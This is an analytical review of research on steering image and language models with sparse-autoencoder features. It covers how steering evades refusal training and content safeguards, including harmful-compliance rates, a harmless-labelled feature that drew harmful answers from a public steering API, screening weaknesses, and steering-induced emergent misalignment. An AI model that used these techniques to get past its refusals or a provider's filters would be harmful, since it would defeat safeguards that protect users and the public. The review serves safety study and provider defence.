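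These results are good evidence that feature steering can reduce unsafe pictures when a provider controls it and attackers can only write prompts, but not that it would stop a user who can steer. Like other safeguards in the text encoder, the method could not remove what a user later paints onto the patches, as in Goodfire's app. Kim and Ghadiyaram also used the method to add concepts, such as making cars blue and adding winter to a picture of a tree and a bench. They didn't measure what happens when someone uses it to add unsafe content.

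### How clean are the edits?

Daujotas, Goodfire, and Kim and Ghadiyaram all described edits that left pictures looking good. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They tested four SAE systems on removing an object, such as a horse or a bird, from a model's pictures. They then used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check each result for visible artefacts.

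Cassano and colleagues also tried using the SAE only to find the object, without steering. They overwrote the patches where the SAE detected the object with activations from elsewhere in the same picture.

| System | Artefacts with no intervention | Artefacts with SAE steering | Artefacts with patch replacement | Object gone after SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 2% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% |
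| SAEmnesia | 2% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% |
| G-SAE | 2% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% |
| SAE for SDXL-Turbo | 1% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% |

The automated judge may have been lenient. In a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of human annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of those that SAEmnesia had steered, while the judge found them in only 39.5%. The removal scores can also be misleading, because an object counts as removed when a classifier no longer recognises it, even if the edit has ruined the picture.

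The artefacts likely arose because steering pushed activations outside the range the image network normally handles. With typical settings, between 45% and 100% of the steered activations, depending on the system, had lengths that did not overlap with those of ordinary ones. Losing the part of an activation that the SAE can't rebuild is probably not the main cause, since artefacts were common both in the two systems that discard that part and in the two that keep it.

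This finding weakens the claim that features are precise controls, but it offers only limited reassurance about misuse, because Cassano and colleagues tested removing concepts rather than adding them. Removal sets features to negative strengths, which an SAE never produces itself, so these edits are outside the model's normal range from the start. Someone who adds a concept can stay within the range of strengths that occurs in real pictures. Daujotas went well beyond that range for the template pictures, and the reviewer still recognised the intended change in 88% of them. Language models seem to have a similar asymmetry. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up one feature was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required changing several features.

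The artefact rate also varied widely by subject. For SAeUron, it was 98% for birds but 31% for humans. A flawed picture can still break a provider's rules, and a person who can generate pictures in seconds can throw away the bad ones and keep trying.

Adding concepts can also degrade images. One reader who tried 15 to 20 features in Daujotas's playground found that this tended to happen quickly. The evidence suggests that moderate additions often look fine but strong or numerous ones often don't. Nobody has yet measured artefacts from added concepts as carefully as Cassano and colleagues did for removed objects.

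Steering can be effective at keeping nudity out despite the artefacts. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector counted 743 exposed body parts in the ordinary model's pictures, 18 after steering with SAeUron and 21 after patch replacement. A provider might accept some spoiled pictures for such a large reduction, especially if it steers only when the SAE detects the concept. Patch replacement seems the better choice where it is available, since it removed nearly as much nudity and produced far fewer artefacts in the tests with objects.

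### Has anyone made prohibited pictures with a released dictionary?

None of the work described above shows this, either in a measured test or in a reported incident. The closest measurement is in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, an audit by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026). They found that steering could bring back some erased concepts, including nudity, but they used a dictionary they had trained themselves.

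Someone could probably still produce such pictures with a released dictionary. Daujotas found features for nudity and injury in a dictionary that anyone can download, and most of the sampled features visibly changed a picture in the expected way. Goodfire showed that features can determine a picture's subject without a prompt. The success rate is unknown, and it could be high for simple nudity and low for anything that depends on a particular arrangement of people and objects.

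The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. A person who steers an open model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider, and nobody can tell from the finished picture whether its subject came from a prompt or a feature. Investigators who found a prohibited picture would have little reason to suspect steering, particularly as people can often get explicit pictures from open models by prompting for them.

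A provider could fill the gap before releasing an image tool. It could generate images from harmless prompts, with and without steering towards the concepts it forbids, and run its own output filter on them. Trained reviewers could then check a sample for images the filter missed, and the provider could publish only the overall rates. For sexual content involving children, where even a test image may be illegal, it would have to test something else, such as whether the interface rejects the steering request before the model generates an image.

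## Can steering with dictionary features override refusal training in language models?

Steering with dictionary features can make language models answer requests they otherwise refuse. Researchers have measured how often this happens, which nobody has done for prohibited pictures. In the most detailed study, steering with a typical feature got answers to about one in twenty harmful requests. Random directions, which represent no concept, worked about as often, so removing dangerous-looking features from a steering interface would do little to protect refusals.

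### A scam email from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues reported an early example in their May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model read scam emails, and Anthropic presumes that it helps the model recognise them and warn people not to reply. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when the researchers activated the feature strongly enough.

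The published example is less clear-cut than this summary suggests, because steering both overcame a refusal and made the email more like a scam, combining the refusal route with the content route. The prompt asked for an email requesting money, without mentioning a scam. Claude refused on the grounds that such a message would be unethical and possibly illegal without a legitimate reason. With the feature turned up, it wrote an urgent appeal for a very large sum. There would have been little reason for a prompt filter to block the request, since people often ask for money honestly.

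Refusal training can still affect a steered model's output even when it no longer prevents harmful text. In another experiment, the team strongly activated a feature related to hatred and slurs, and Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it.

These are single examples, so they don't provide a success rate, but they show that Claude could still write this material after refusal training. Anthropic said the research added no capabilities to the model and only identified existing parts of it.

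Anthropic also pointed out that users of its models can't manipulate features in this way, and that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards in much simpler ways. Both points seem right, so the result matters most for hosted steering interfaces.

### Testing harmless steering

The scam-email feature closely matched the harm it produced. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., published September 2025, revised February 2026) examines whether steering with no harmful purpose also weakens refusals. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

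The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, physical harm and privacy. Without steering, the models' harmful compliance rate was 0%.

The main test used three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions. For Llama, they also tested 1,000 features from an SAE that Goodfire had trained. They tried every direction on every request, so each set of 1,000 produced 100,000 answers.

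Without the random directions as a control, the researchers could not have told whether a refusal failed because of the concept they added or just because of the size of the disturbance.

The researchers chose moderate steering strengths that left the models' general abilities largely intact. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by less than 1%. Someone using the steered model for ordinary work might therefore not notice that its refusals had become less reliable.

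Another language model, Qwen3 8B, judged the answers. It had instructions to count an answer as harmful only if it contained harmful content closely related to the request. Incoherent or repetitive answers always counted as safe, and a harmful answer with a disclaimer still counted as harmful.

These rules matter because a steered model may produce gibberish, or may apologise and then comply. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler method, counting an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish without such a phrase therefore counts as a failure to refuse, while an apology followed by full instructions counts as a refusal. The judge used by Korznikov and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a provider cares about.

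To check the judge, people reviewed one answer that it had labelled harmful for each of the 100 requests, all from Llama under random steering. They found that six were safe, which gives a precision of 94%. If the same error rate applied to all the flagged answers, an average compliance rate of 4.6% would fall to about 4.3%. The review did not cover answers labelled safe, so the number of harmful answers the judge missed is unknown.

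Llama refused all 100 requests in the collection without steering. The same check implies that, for every request, steering in at least one random direction made Llama give an answer that the judge flagged as harmful. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 94 of the 100.

### How often refusals failed

In the table, a direction succeeds on a request if the judge classed the steered answer as harmful.

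| Model and type of direction | Average harmful compliance rate | Directions that succeeded on at least five requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random directions | 4.6% | 387 of 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | 4.6% | 353 or 668 of 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random directions | 3.8% | 313 of 1,000 |

The paper's text gives a count of 353 for the SAE features, but a figure caption gives 668. The lower count seems more likely, since random directions had the same average compliance rate and 387 of them reached five requests. The conclusion that many features can weaken refusals holds with either count.

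Harmful compliance rates vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. With random directions, Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. The paper's headline range for random steering, 1% to 13%, covers different models and requests. Its upper end matches Llama's rate for fraud and deception, so it isn't the average for a particularly weak model.

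In the first version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues reported higher rates of harmful compliance, 2% to 27% for random directions and a further 2 to 4 percentage points for SAE features. In the revised abstract, which also appears on the website of the machine-learning conference where they presented the work, they call the harmful potential of features "comparable" to that of random directions. Even at the lower rates, steering clearly broke the models' refusals, since the models complied with none of the requests before steering. But the revision weakens the claim that features are more harmful than random directions.

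A 4.6% rate of harmful answers offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, getting one harmful answer would take an average of about eight random directions at a rate of 13%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. A hosted service could notice 1,000 attempts, but eight could easily pass as ordinary experimentation. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that weak effects can be combined into a stronger one that carries over to new requests, so success rates can exceed these averages.

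The average is a poor guide for a developer who steers a model for a legitimate reason, because they will usually choose one feature and keep using it. Of the 1,000 features, 183 succeeded on none of the requests, while the most damaging one succeeded on 35, so two developers could make equally innocent choices and end up with very different models.

### Harmless labels and the problem of screening

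Steering with each of the other 817 features overrode refusal on at least one request. Some of the most damaging features had labels about grammar, lists or branding. In one example the researchers highlight, a feature labelled as a foreign language made Llama answer in that language, as expected, but also made it comply with a request it had previously refused.

A reviewer who removed features with alarming labels would have left these in. Better labels might not solve the problem either. The language feature's label accurately described the intended effect but didn't mention the side effect.

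A provider might instead look for features that point along the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most damaging features with a known refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.027, so this check would have missed these features too.

The remaining option is to test each feature on some harmful requests and remove those that make the model comply. The researchers found that this works poorly with a small set of requests. A feature that worked in one category of request was often little more likely than usual to work on a request from another, although features that worked in difficult categories did slightly better in easy ones. No feature worked on every request. The researchers concluded that comprehensive screening is impractical, because a provider would have to test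 every feature against a large and growing collection of requests.

A short test can catch the worst features but will miss many that do moderate damage. Suppose a feature succeeds on five of the 100 requests and a provider tests it on ten chosen at random. The chance that the ten include none of those five is about 58%, so the feature would probably pass. The feature that succeeded on 35 requests would have only about a 1% chance of passing.

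If the provider tested every feature on all 100 requests and rejected any that overrode refusal even once, it would lose 817 of the 1,000 features. The remaining 183 might still override refusal on requests outside the collection.

Even so, the results suggest that screening could be more useful than the researchers conclude. At a compliance rate of 4.6%, features succeeded on an average of 4.6 of the 100 requests. If all features were equally risky and their successes were independent, only about ten of the 1,000 would have succeeded on none. In fact 183 did, so some features seem to be safer than others, at least on these requests. Screening could lower the average risk of an interface, but a provider couldn't use it to certify that a feature is safe.

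### Harmful answers through a public API

Korznikov and colleagues also tested one of the more damaging features on Goodfire's public API. The feature had a harmless label that would probably have passed a manual review, and people could have used it for ordinary purposes such as adjusting a writing style. With the API's default steering settings, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to two requests in the paper's main text and three in an appendix, despite the filters that Goodfire reported using.

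This test is a useful addition to the laboratory results because it used default settings, showing that refusals could fail at a strength the provider had chosen for ordinary users. But the researchers picked a feature they already knew to be effective and presented selected examples, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would have encountered the problem.

In some answers, the model also began with a disclaimer or a refusal before complying. In others, it presented the harmful material as fiction or a hypothetical scenario. An output filter that gives much weight to the opening sentences, or a person skimming a log, could mistake such answers for refusals. Providers that test steered models should therefore have the judge read complete answers.

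### Older models and one dictionary

The three models in the main test date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training methods have changed since then, and the strongest current models may refuse more robustly. The researchers tried random steering on some larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, but they tested SAE features only on Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE trained at one layer. Another SAE might contain safer or more damaging features.

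Increasing model size alone probably doesn't solve the problem, since *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that other kinds of steering vectors also weakened refusals in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't steer the leading closed models, so they can't repeat these tests on them. The companies that run those models could do the tests and publish the refusal rates without publishing the steering directions.

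Korznikov and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which gives the same answer each time. Many chat services choose tokens partly at random, so a user who repeats a request may get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Measuring this variation would require more than one answer for each pairing of steering direction and request.

A harmful compliance rate doesn't measure how much damage the answers could do. JailbreakBench includes requests for serious violence, but its fraud category, where Llama did worst, includes a request for help with fake customer reviews. The judge counted a harmful answer to either as one failure. A small model may also know too little to give useful help with the more dangerous requests, even when it doesn't refuse them anymore. For a provider, the rates are better evidence of how reliable refusal training is than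 of how much harm would follow if it failed.

### What the dictionary adds

If random directions weaken refusals about as well as features do, access to steering matters more than access to the dictionary. Hiding the labels, deleting every feature that sounds harmful or keeping the whole dictionary private would not protect refusals if users could still add their own vectors. Even an interface restricted to harmless features would carry some risk, since those features can weaken refusals as a side effect.

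The matching averages of 4.6% are only rough evidence that features and random directions cause equal harm, because the researchers applied the two at different depths in Llama. Random directions probably have less effect at the depth used for the features. In a separate test with a single dangerous request, and with the same depth and strength for both, features produced harmful compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions did.

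*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026) argues that comparisons between SAE features and other directions are unconvincing without matched controls. The single-request test is better matched than the much broader 100-request test, but one request is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Together, the tests suggest that ordinary features are at least as damaging as random directions, and perhaps somewhat more.

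They also measured a sample of features rather than the best ones a determined person could find. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) searched two open chat models for features that cause refusals, then changed those features and confirmed the effect on several collections of harmful requests. A dictionary can therefore help someone target refusals more deliberately than trying directions at random, though people can also find a refusal direction without a dictionary.

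The dictionary matters more for adding content than for overriding refusals. A random direction might stop a model from refusing to write an email, but it can't be relied on to make the email fraudulent. The Anthropic team also tried steering Claude 3 Sonnet with directions computed from a few contrasting examples. In most cases these did not change the model's behaviour as intended, even where a dictionary feature had worked. Removing harmful features from an interface can therefore make it harder for users to add forbidden themes, but it does little to preserve refusals.

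## Why can steering towards a harmless concept weaken refusals?

There are three main explanations. A harmless concept's direction may point partly away from the refusal direction, so steering towards the concept also weakens refusal. Steering may change the first few words of an answer, and the model tends to continue as it began. Or it may push activations outside the range covered by refusal training, where refusals become unreliable. A provider could correct for the first effect with a simple calculation, but the evidence suggests this would remove only a small part of the problem.

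Steering often has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open language models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time. Another model scored the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering towards one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

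Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models largely depends on a single direction. Adding this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then r · x is the refusal reading of an activation x. Steering with strength a along a direction v, also of length 1, changes this reading by

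a · (v · r)

Here v · r is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is negative if they point away from each other. At a strength of 10, a cosine of −0.3 lowers the reading by 3, and a cosine of −0.03 lowers it by 0.3.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the main evidence that this matters. It steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of JailbreakBench's harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included simple jailbreaks, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others.

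A trait's meaning was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models comply more, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer. The cosine between a trait's direction and the refusal direction was a much better guide in five of the six models, where it explained 85% to 91% of the variation between traits in how quickly attack success rose with steering strength. In the smallest model, it explained 2%.

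These percentages probably overstate the support for the explanation. They come from the type of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, and the published statistics imply only about nine directions per model. The researchers also calculated the rise in attack success from the difference between steering forwards and backwards. Any damage that steering does equally both ways cancels out, so the calculation couldn't have detected a general disturbance.

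A further experiment tested overlap more directly. Before steering, the researchers removed the part of each direction that overlapped with refusal:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

The resulting vector, v′, is perpendicular to r, so adding it leaves the refusal reading unchanged at the steered layer. Steering with v′ still raised attack success, and the average effect was only 11% to 25% smaller, depending on the model. With one type of jailbreak, for example, the effect fell from 12.7 to 10.2 points in the largest model. If overlap were the whole explanation, the effect would have almost disappeared, so overlap seems to be a cause but a fairly small one. The researchers suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may turn a perpendicular change into one that affects refusal.

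### Features with almost no overlap

The overlap explanation fits SAE features even less well. Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.027 for the most damaging features, which barely differs from chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with either sign. Four of the seven most damaging features had slightly positive cosines and three had slightly negative ones, although only one sign would lower the refusal reading.

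Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports a strong relationship for Qwen2.5 7B, which Ong and colleagues also tested, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of requests might explain it, because Ong and colleagues used borderline requests, some of which a model should answer, while the other paper used clearly harmful requests with jailbreaks.

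They also object to using cosines more generally. The cosine of two directions is the same whichever of them a person steers along, so neither it nor any other symmetrical measure can predict both side effects when they differ, as they often do. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this.

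However, two directions with a low cosine may still work by similar means. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal directions obtained by three methods in two small models. The cosines between the directions were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through inside the model overlapped by about 90% or more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that distinct refusal directions draw on many of the same SAE features.

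These results don't rule out an indirect overlap, in which a harmless feature reaches the refusal mechanism only after later layers have processed it. Ong and colleagues provide some support for this. They estimated from unsteered text how later layers transform a steering direction, then used the estimate to predict whether major side effects would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. These predictions were right in 68% to 78% of cases, much better than simple baselines. But they covered all kinds of behaviour, and the directions that Cheng and colleagues compared were all designed to change refusal. Nobody has yet traced the damaging SAE features through the later layers in the same way.

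### The first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The probability of an answer y to a request x can therefore be split in two:

P(y | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

Refusals often open with a stock phrase such as an apology. If refusal training mainly affects the opening, steering only has to make a different opening more likely. The model will then tend to continue in a way that fits that opening.

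Xiong and colleagues propose this explanation for the effects of their compliance and JSON vectors. They measured those effects on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B. The explanation is intuitive for JSON, since an answer that starts with a curly bracket can't start with an apology.

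To test it, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each token. The two models differed most over the first few tokens, and then the gap quickly shrank. This is what the explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence that openings cause the harm. Both models were processing the same harmful answer, so after its compliant opening, even the unsteered model may have given a high probability to the rest.

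However, some of the harmful answers from Goodfire's API began with a refusal, so a compliant opening isn't necessary for a harmful answer. In models that write out their reasoning first, the text that affects refusal may also be longer than a few words. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in these models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and that the reasoning partly counteracts steering unless the model writes it again while steered.

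The opening phrases of refusals may be closely connected to the overlap between a harmless concept's direction and the refusal direction, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links the structure of the refusal direction to the opening phrases that models learn during refusal training.

Xiong and colleagues also looked at how steering changes the model's representation of the request. Without steering, a probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy. With the compliance vector, 60.8% of harmful requests ended up on the harmless side of a boundary drawn on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and with the JSON vector 58.2% did. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the map distorts distances between activations. Applying a probe directly to the steered activations would be a better test.

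If this shift is real, it resembles overlap, except that the direction involved represents harmfulness rather than refusal. The model would fail to refuse because it no longer represented the request as harmful.

### Why plain requests can miss the damage

A model may refuse some requests by a wide margin and others only narrowly. Suppose it refuses whenever a harmfulness score exceeds 1. A plain harmful request scores 3, and the same request disguised by a jailbreak scores 1.3. If steering lowers both scores by 0.5, the model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 2.5, but answers the disguised one, which now scores 0.8. Testing only plain requests would not reveal this problem.

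Goyal and Daumé found this pattern in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, where they steered models to reduce overrefusal, the refusal of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They designed every method in the results below to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The adversarial test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, giving 2,500 prompts. A classifier trained to detect harmful content judged the answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

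| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Adversarial requests, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Most of the changes on plain requests were too small to distinguish from chance. On adversarial requests, the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. General knowledge and mathematics scores also mostly held up, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either.

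Goyal and Daumé explain the difference much as in the example above. When they mapped the activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that makes a model answer harmless-looking requests more often can therefore also make it answer harmful requests with jailbreaks.

Their methods were all meant to increase compliance, so the results don't show that steering towards an unrelated concept would also increase it. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* also found larger effects with jailbreaks than without them, and the traits it tested weren't chosen for any connection to refusal. Providers should therefore include adversarial requests when they test steered models.

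### General disturbance

Activations from ordinary text seem to occupy only a small part of the activation space. Refusal training shapes the model's behaviour there and may have unpredictable effects elsewhere. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering as a push out of this region, with the model becoming less capable as the push gets stronger. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering in a straight line produced less natural outputs than steering along the curved region that ordinary activations occupy.

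Steering in random directions weakens refusals, even though these directions barely overlap with the refusal direction. This is the best evidence that disturbing the model's activations can itself affect refusals. The effect also depends on where in the model the steering is applied. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that steering interferes with how the model forms a decision to refuse, rather than suppressing that decision afterwards.

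But the disturbance can't harm everything the model does equally, since the same steering barely affected Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Perhaps refusals are more fragile because they often depend on a narrow margin between refusing and complying. A multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right letter remains the most probable.

Ong and colleagues found much smaller effects from random directions, which changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. This is evidence against the idea that any large enough push seriously changes behaviour, but rare failures may barely change an average. If random steering moved 4.6% of the answers to harmful requests (the share that became harmful in Llama 3.1 8B) by three points, the most the scale allows, the average score for those requests would change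 by about 0.14. Only one of the six sets of prompts was about safety, so the average over all six would change by about 0.02, and by even less once behaviours unrelated to refusal were included.

Disturbance also doesn't easily explain why steering sometimes makes models safer. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, at least one of the directions that lowered attack success also made models refuse more harmless requests. Garbled answers could account for the lower attack success, but the extra refusals suggest a stronger tendency to refuse, which overlap explains better.

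### Broad misalignment from a narrow direction

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether steering can have the same effect without retraining the model. It derived steering directions from how training on insecure code changed activations, then applied them to the original models.

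The tests covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and two collections containing 613 harmful requests in total. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. Depending on the model and the collection, 0% to 4% of answers were misaligned without steering and 11% to 62% with it. Steering Qwen3.5 27B produced rates of 23% and 35% on the two collections, slightly higher than the 20% and 29% for the version trained on insecure code. Steering with directions from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rates.

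Cao and colleagues call this broad misalignment, and the harmful answers did cover many subjects besides code. But both collections consist of direct harmful requests, so the tests mostly measured a loss of refusal. Earlier work on emergent misalignment emphasised open-ended questions, which a model could answer disturbingly while still refusing direct requests. The results are therefore better evidence that a narrow direction can weaken refusals across many subjects than that it gives a model generally bad aims.

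A control experiment with secure code helps to distinguish the effect of a direction's content from the effect of disturbing the model. Directions derived in the same way from training on secure code produced no misaligned answers to the 613 requests, and all but one answer were coherent. So an arbitrary push doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. However, Cao and colleagues didn't scale the two kinds of direction to the same length, so the secure-code directions may also have disturbed the model less.

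In one series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at the lowest steering strength to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the highest, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. A low rate of harmful answers under strong steering can therefore mean that the model can no longer answer coherently, not that its refusals have recovered.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered only while the model processed the request and wrote its first few tokens, but harmful answers continued after the steering stopped. The opening may have led the model to continue that way, but the model could also have used the altered representation of the request when writing later tokens. The experiments therefore don't establish whether the opening was responsible.

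### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about some fairly simple tests:

| Test | Overlap | Openings | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the opposite way at the same strength | Refusals get stronger | Depends on which openings become likelier | Refusals weaken again |
| Keep the refusal reading at its unsteered value in every later layer | Refusals hold | Depends on whether the opening still changes | Refusals can still fail |
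| Start the steered model's answer with a refusal | The model may still comply afterwards | The model keeps refusing | The model may still comply afterwards |
| Keep steered activations within their ordinary range | Refusals still weaken | Refusals still weaken | Refusals hold |

Steering in both directions would be an easy place to start, because the researchers behind *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* have already collected the data. If S(a) is the attack success rate at strength a, the effect divides into two parts:

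one-way part = (S(a) − S(−a)) / 2

two-way part = (S(a) + S(−a)) / 2 − S(0)

Suppose the attack success rate is 20% without steering, 50% with steering in one direction and 30% with steering in the opposite direction. Steering raises the rate by an average of 20 points across the two directions, which looks more like disturbance. Each result differs from that average by 10 points, which overlap could explain. This method only works if the unsteered rate is well above zero. If a model already refuses everything, steering towards refusal can't lower the rate, so overlap alone would seem to produce a two-way effect.

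These explanations can all be true at once. The overlap and disturbance explanations cover how steering changes the activations, while the openings explanation covers how those changes lead to a harmful answer. A harmless feature could slightly lower the refusal reading and also disturb later layers, and the two effects together could be enough to replace an apology with a compliant opening.

The importance of each mechanism probably depends on the steering direction. Overlap with a refusal direction is likely to matter more for traits such as sycophancy, which are closely related to whether a model complies. For a feature about grammar or branding, disturbance or an indirect effect through later layers seems more likely. Measuring the cosine with a refusal direction can therefore help a provider find some risky directions, but a value near zero is not good evidence that a direction is safe.

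## Can a provider make a steering interface safe by choosing what to offer?

A provider can reduce the risk by choosing which features to offer, but removing the ones that look harmful isn't enough. Removing them makes it harder to add forbidden content through steering, but does little to protect the model's refusals, because features with harmless labels can weaken those too. A short list of settings that the provider has tested, backed by an output filter, looks much stronger, although there seems to be no public test of that combination.

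### What Goodfire removed

Goodfire launched its steering API, Ember, on 23 December 2024. Developers could use it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A function called Auto Steer took a short description of a behaviour and chose which features to steer and how strongly, so developers didn't have to find features themselves.

Besides filtering inputs and outputs, Goodfire had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, which safety researchers could still request.

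Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the dictionary for the 8B model and 3.5% from the one for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, and Goodfire didn't say how many. The figures therefore don't show how many features it judged harmful, or whether it treated the smaller model more strictly. Most of the harm it was concerned about involved graphic descriptions of crimes. Goodfire traced the features for these descriptions to the million real chatbot conversations it had drawn its training data from.

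When Goodfire released an earlier preview in September 2024, it claimed only to have filtered out "a significant portion" of harmful features. It gave no estimate of how many it had missed or how often its filters caught harmful output from a steered model. The best outside evidence is the small test in which Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers through the API by using a harmless-looking feature.

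The restrictions also applied only to the hosted service. In January 2025 Goodfire published the dictionaries behind Ember (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Anyone who downloaded them could steer the models without Ember's filters.

In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to its research pages saying it had deprecated the demo and the API. It gave no reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence for or against the safeguards.

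### Smaller previews from Anthropic and Guide Labs

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with a beta steering API in 2024. Developers had to apply, and Anthropic encouraged them to explain who they were and what they planned to do. Those it accepted could steer a subset of Claude's features. They had to agree not to use the API in products, and not to use steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use and end their access at any time. Only a few testers had the API in mid-2024, according to a talk by Anthropic's head of developer relations, who hoped to offer it more widely (Albert, 2024, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*).

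The ban on bypassing Claude's training covers the refusal route, but it only works if testers comply. Anthropic also presented the application process as a way to prioritise demand and didn't explain how it had chosen the features. Its restrictions still had one clear advantage over Goodfire's, because Claude's weights are private and a tester who disliked the limits couldn't download the model and steer it elsewhere.

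A more recent interface is Clarity, from the company Guide Labs. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, present it as a chatbot with a steering button. The user searches for a concept and amplifies or suppresses it. In their example, someone asks about the fauna of Africa, amplifies marine life, and gets an answer about fish. Clarity runs on Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs trained to make its predictions through labelled concepts, so it doesn't need a separate SAE.

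Clarity is a research preview, open by invitation. Plant and Guo don't mention removing concepts, filtering content, limiting steering strength or logging steering settings. Guide Labs may have some of these safeguards, but users can't judge them from the announcement.

The content route works on the underlying model, at least for harmless subjects. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered the base version of Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. The average score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its original quality score. Nguyen didn't test misuse.

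Guide Labs tested steering as a safeguard in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). It suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, or replaced the model's pattern of concepts with the pattern for a refusal. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. That is a large improvement, but Guide Labs did the steering and used the base model, whereas Clarity lets its users steer and uses a version trained to follow instructions.

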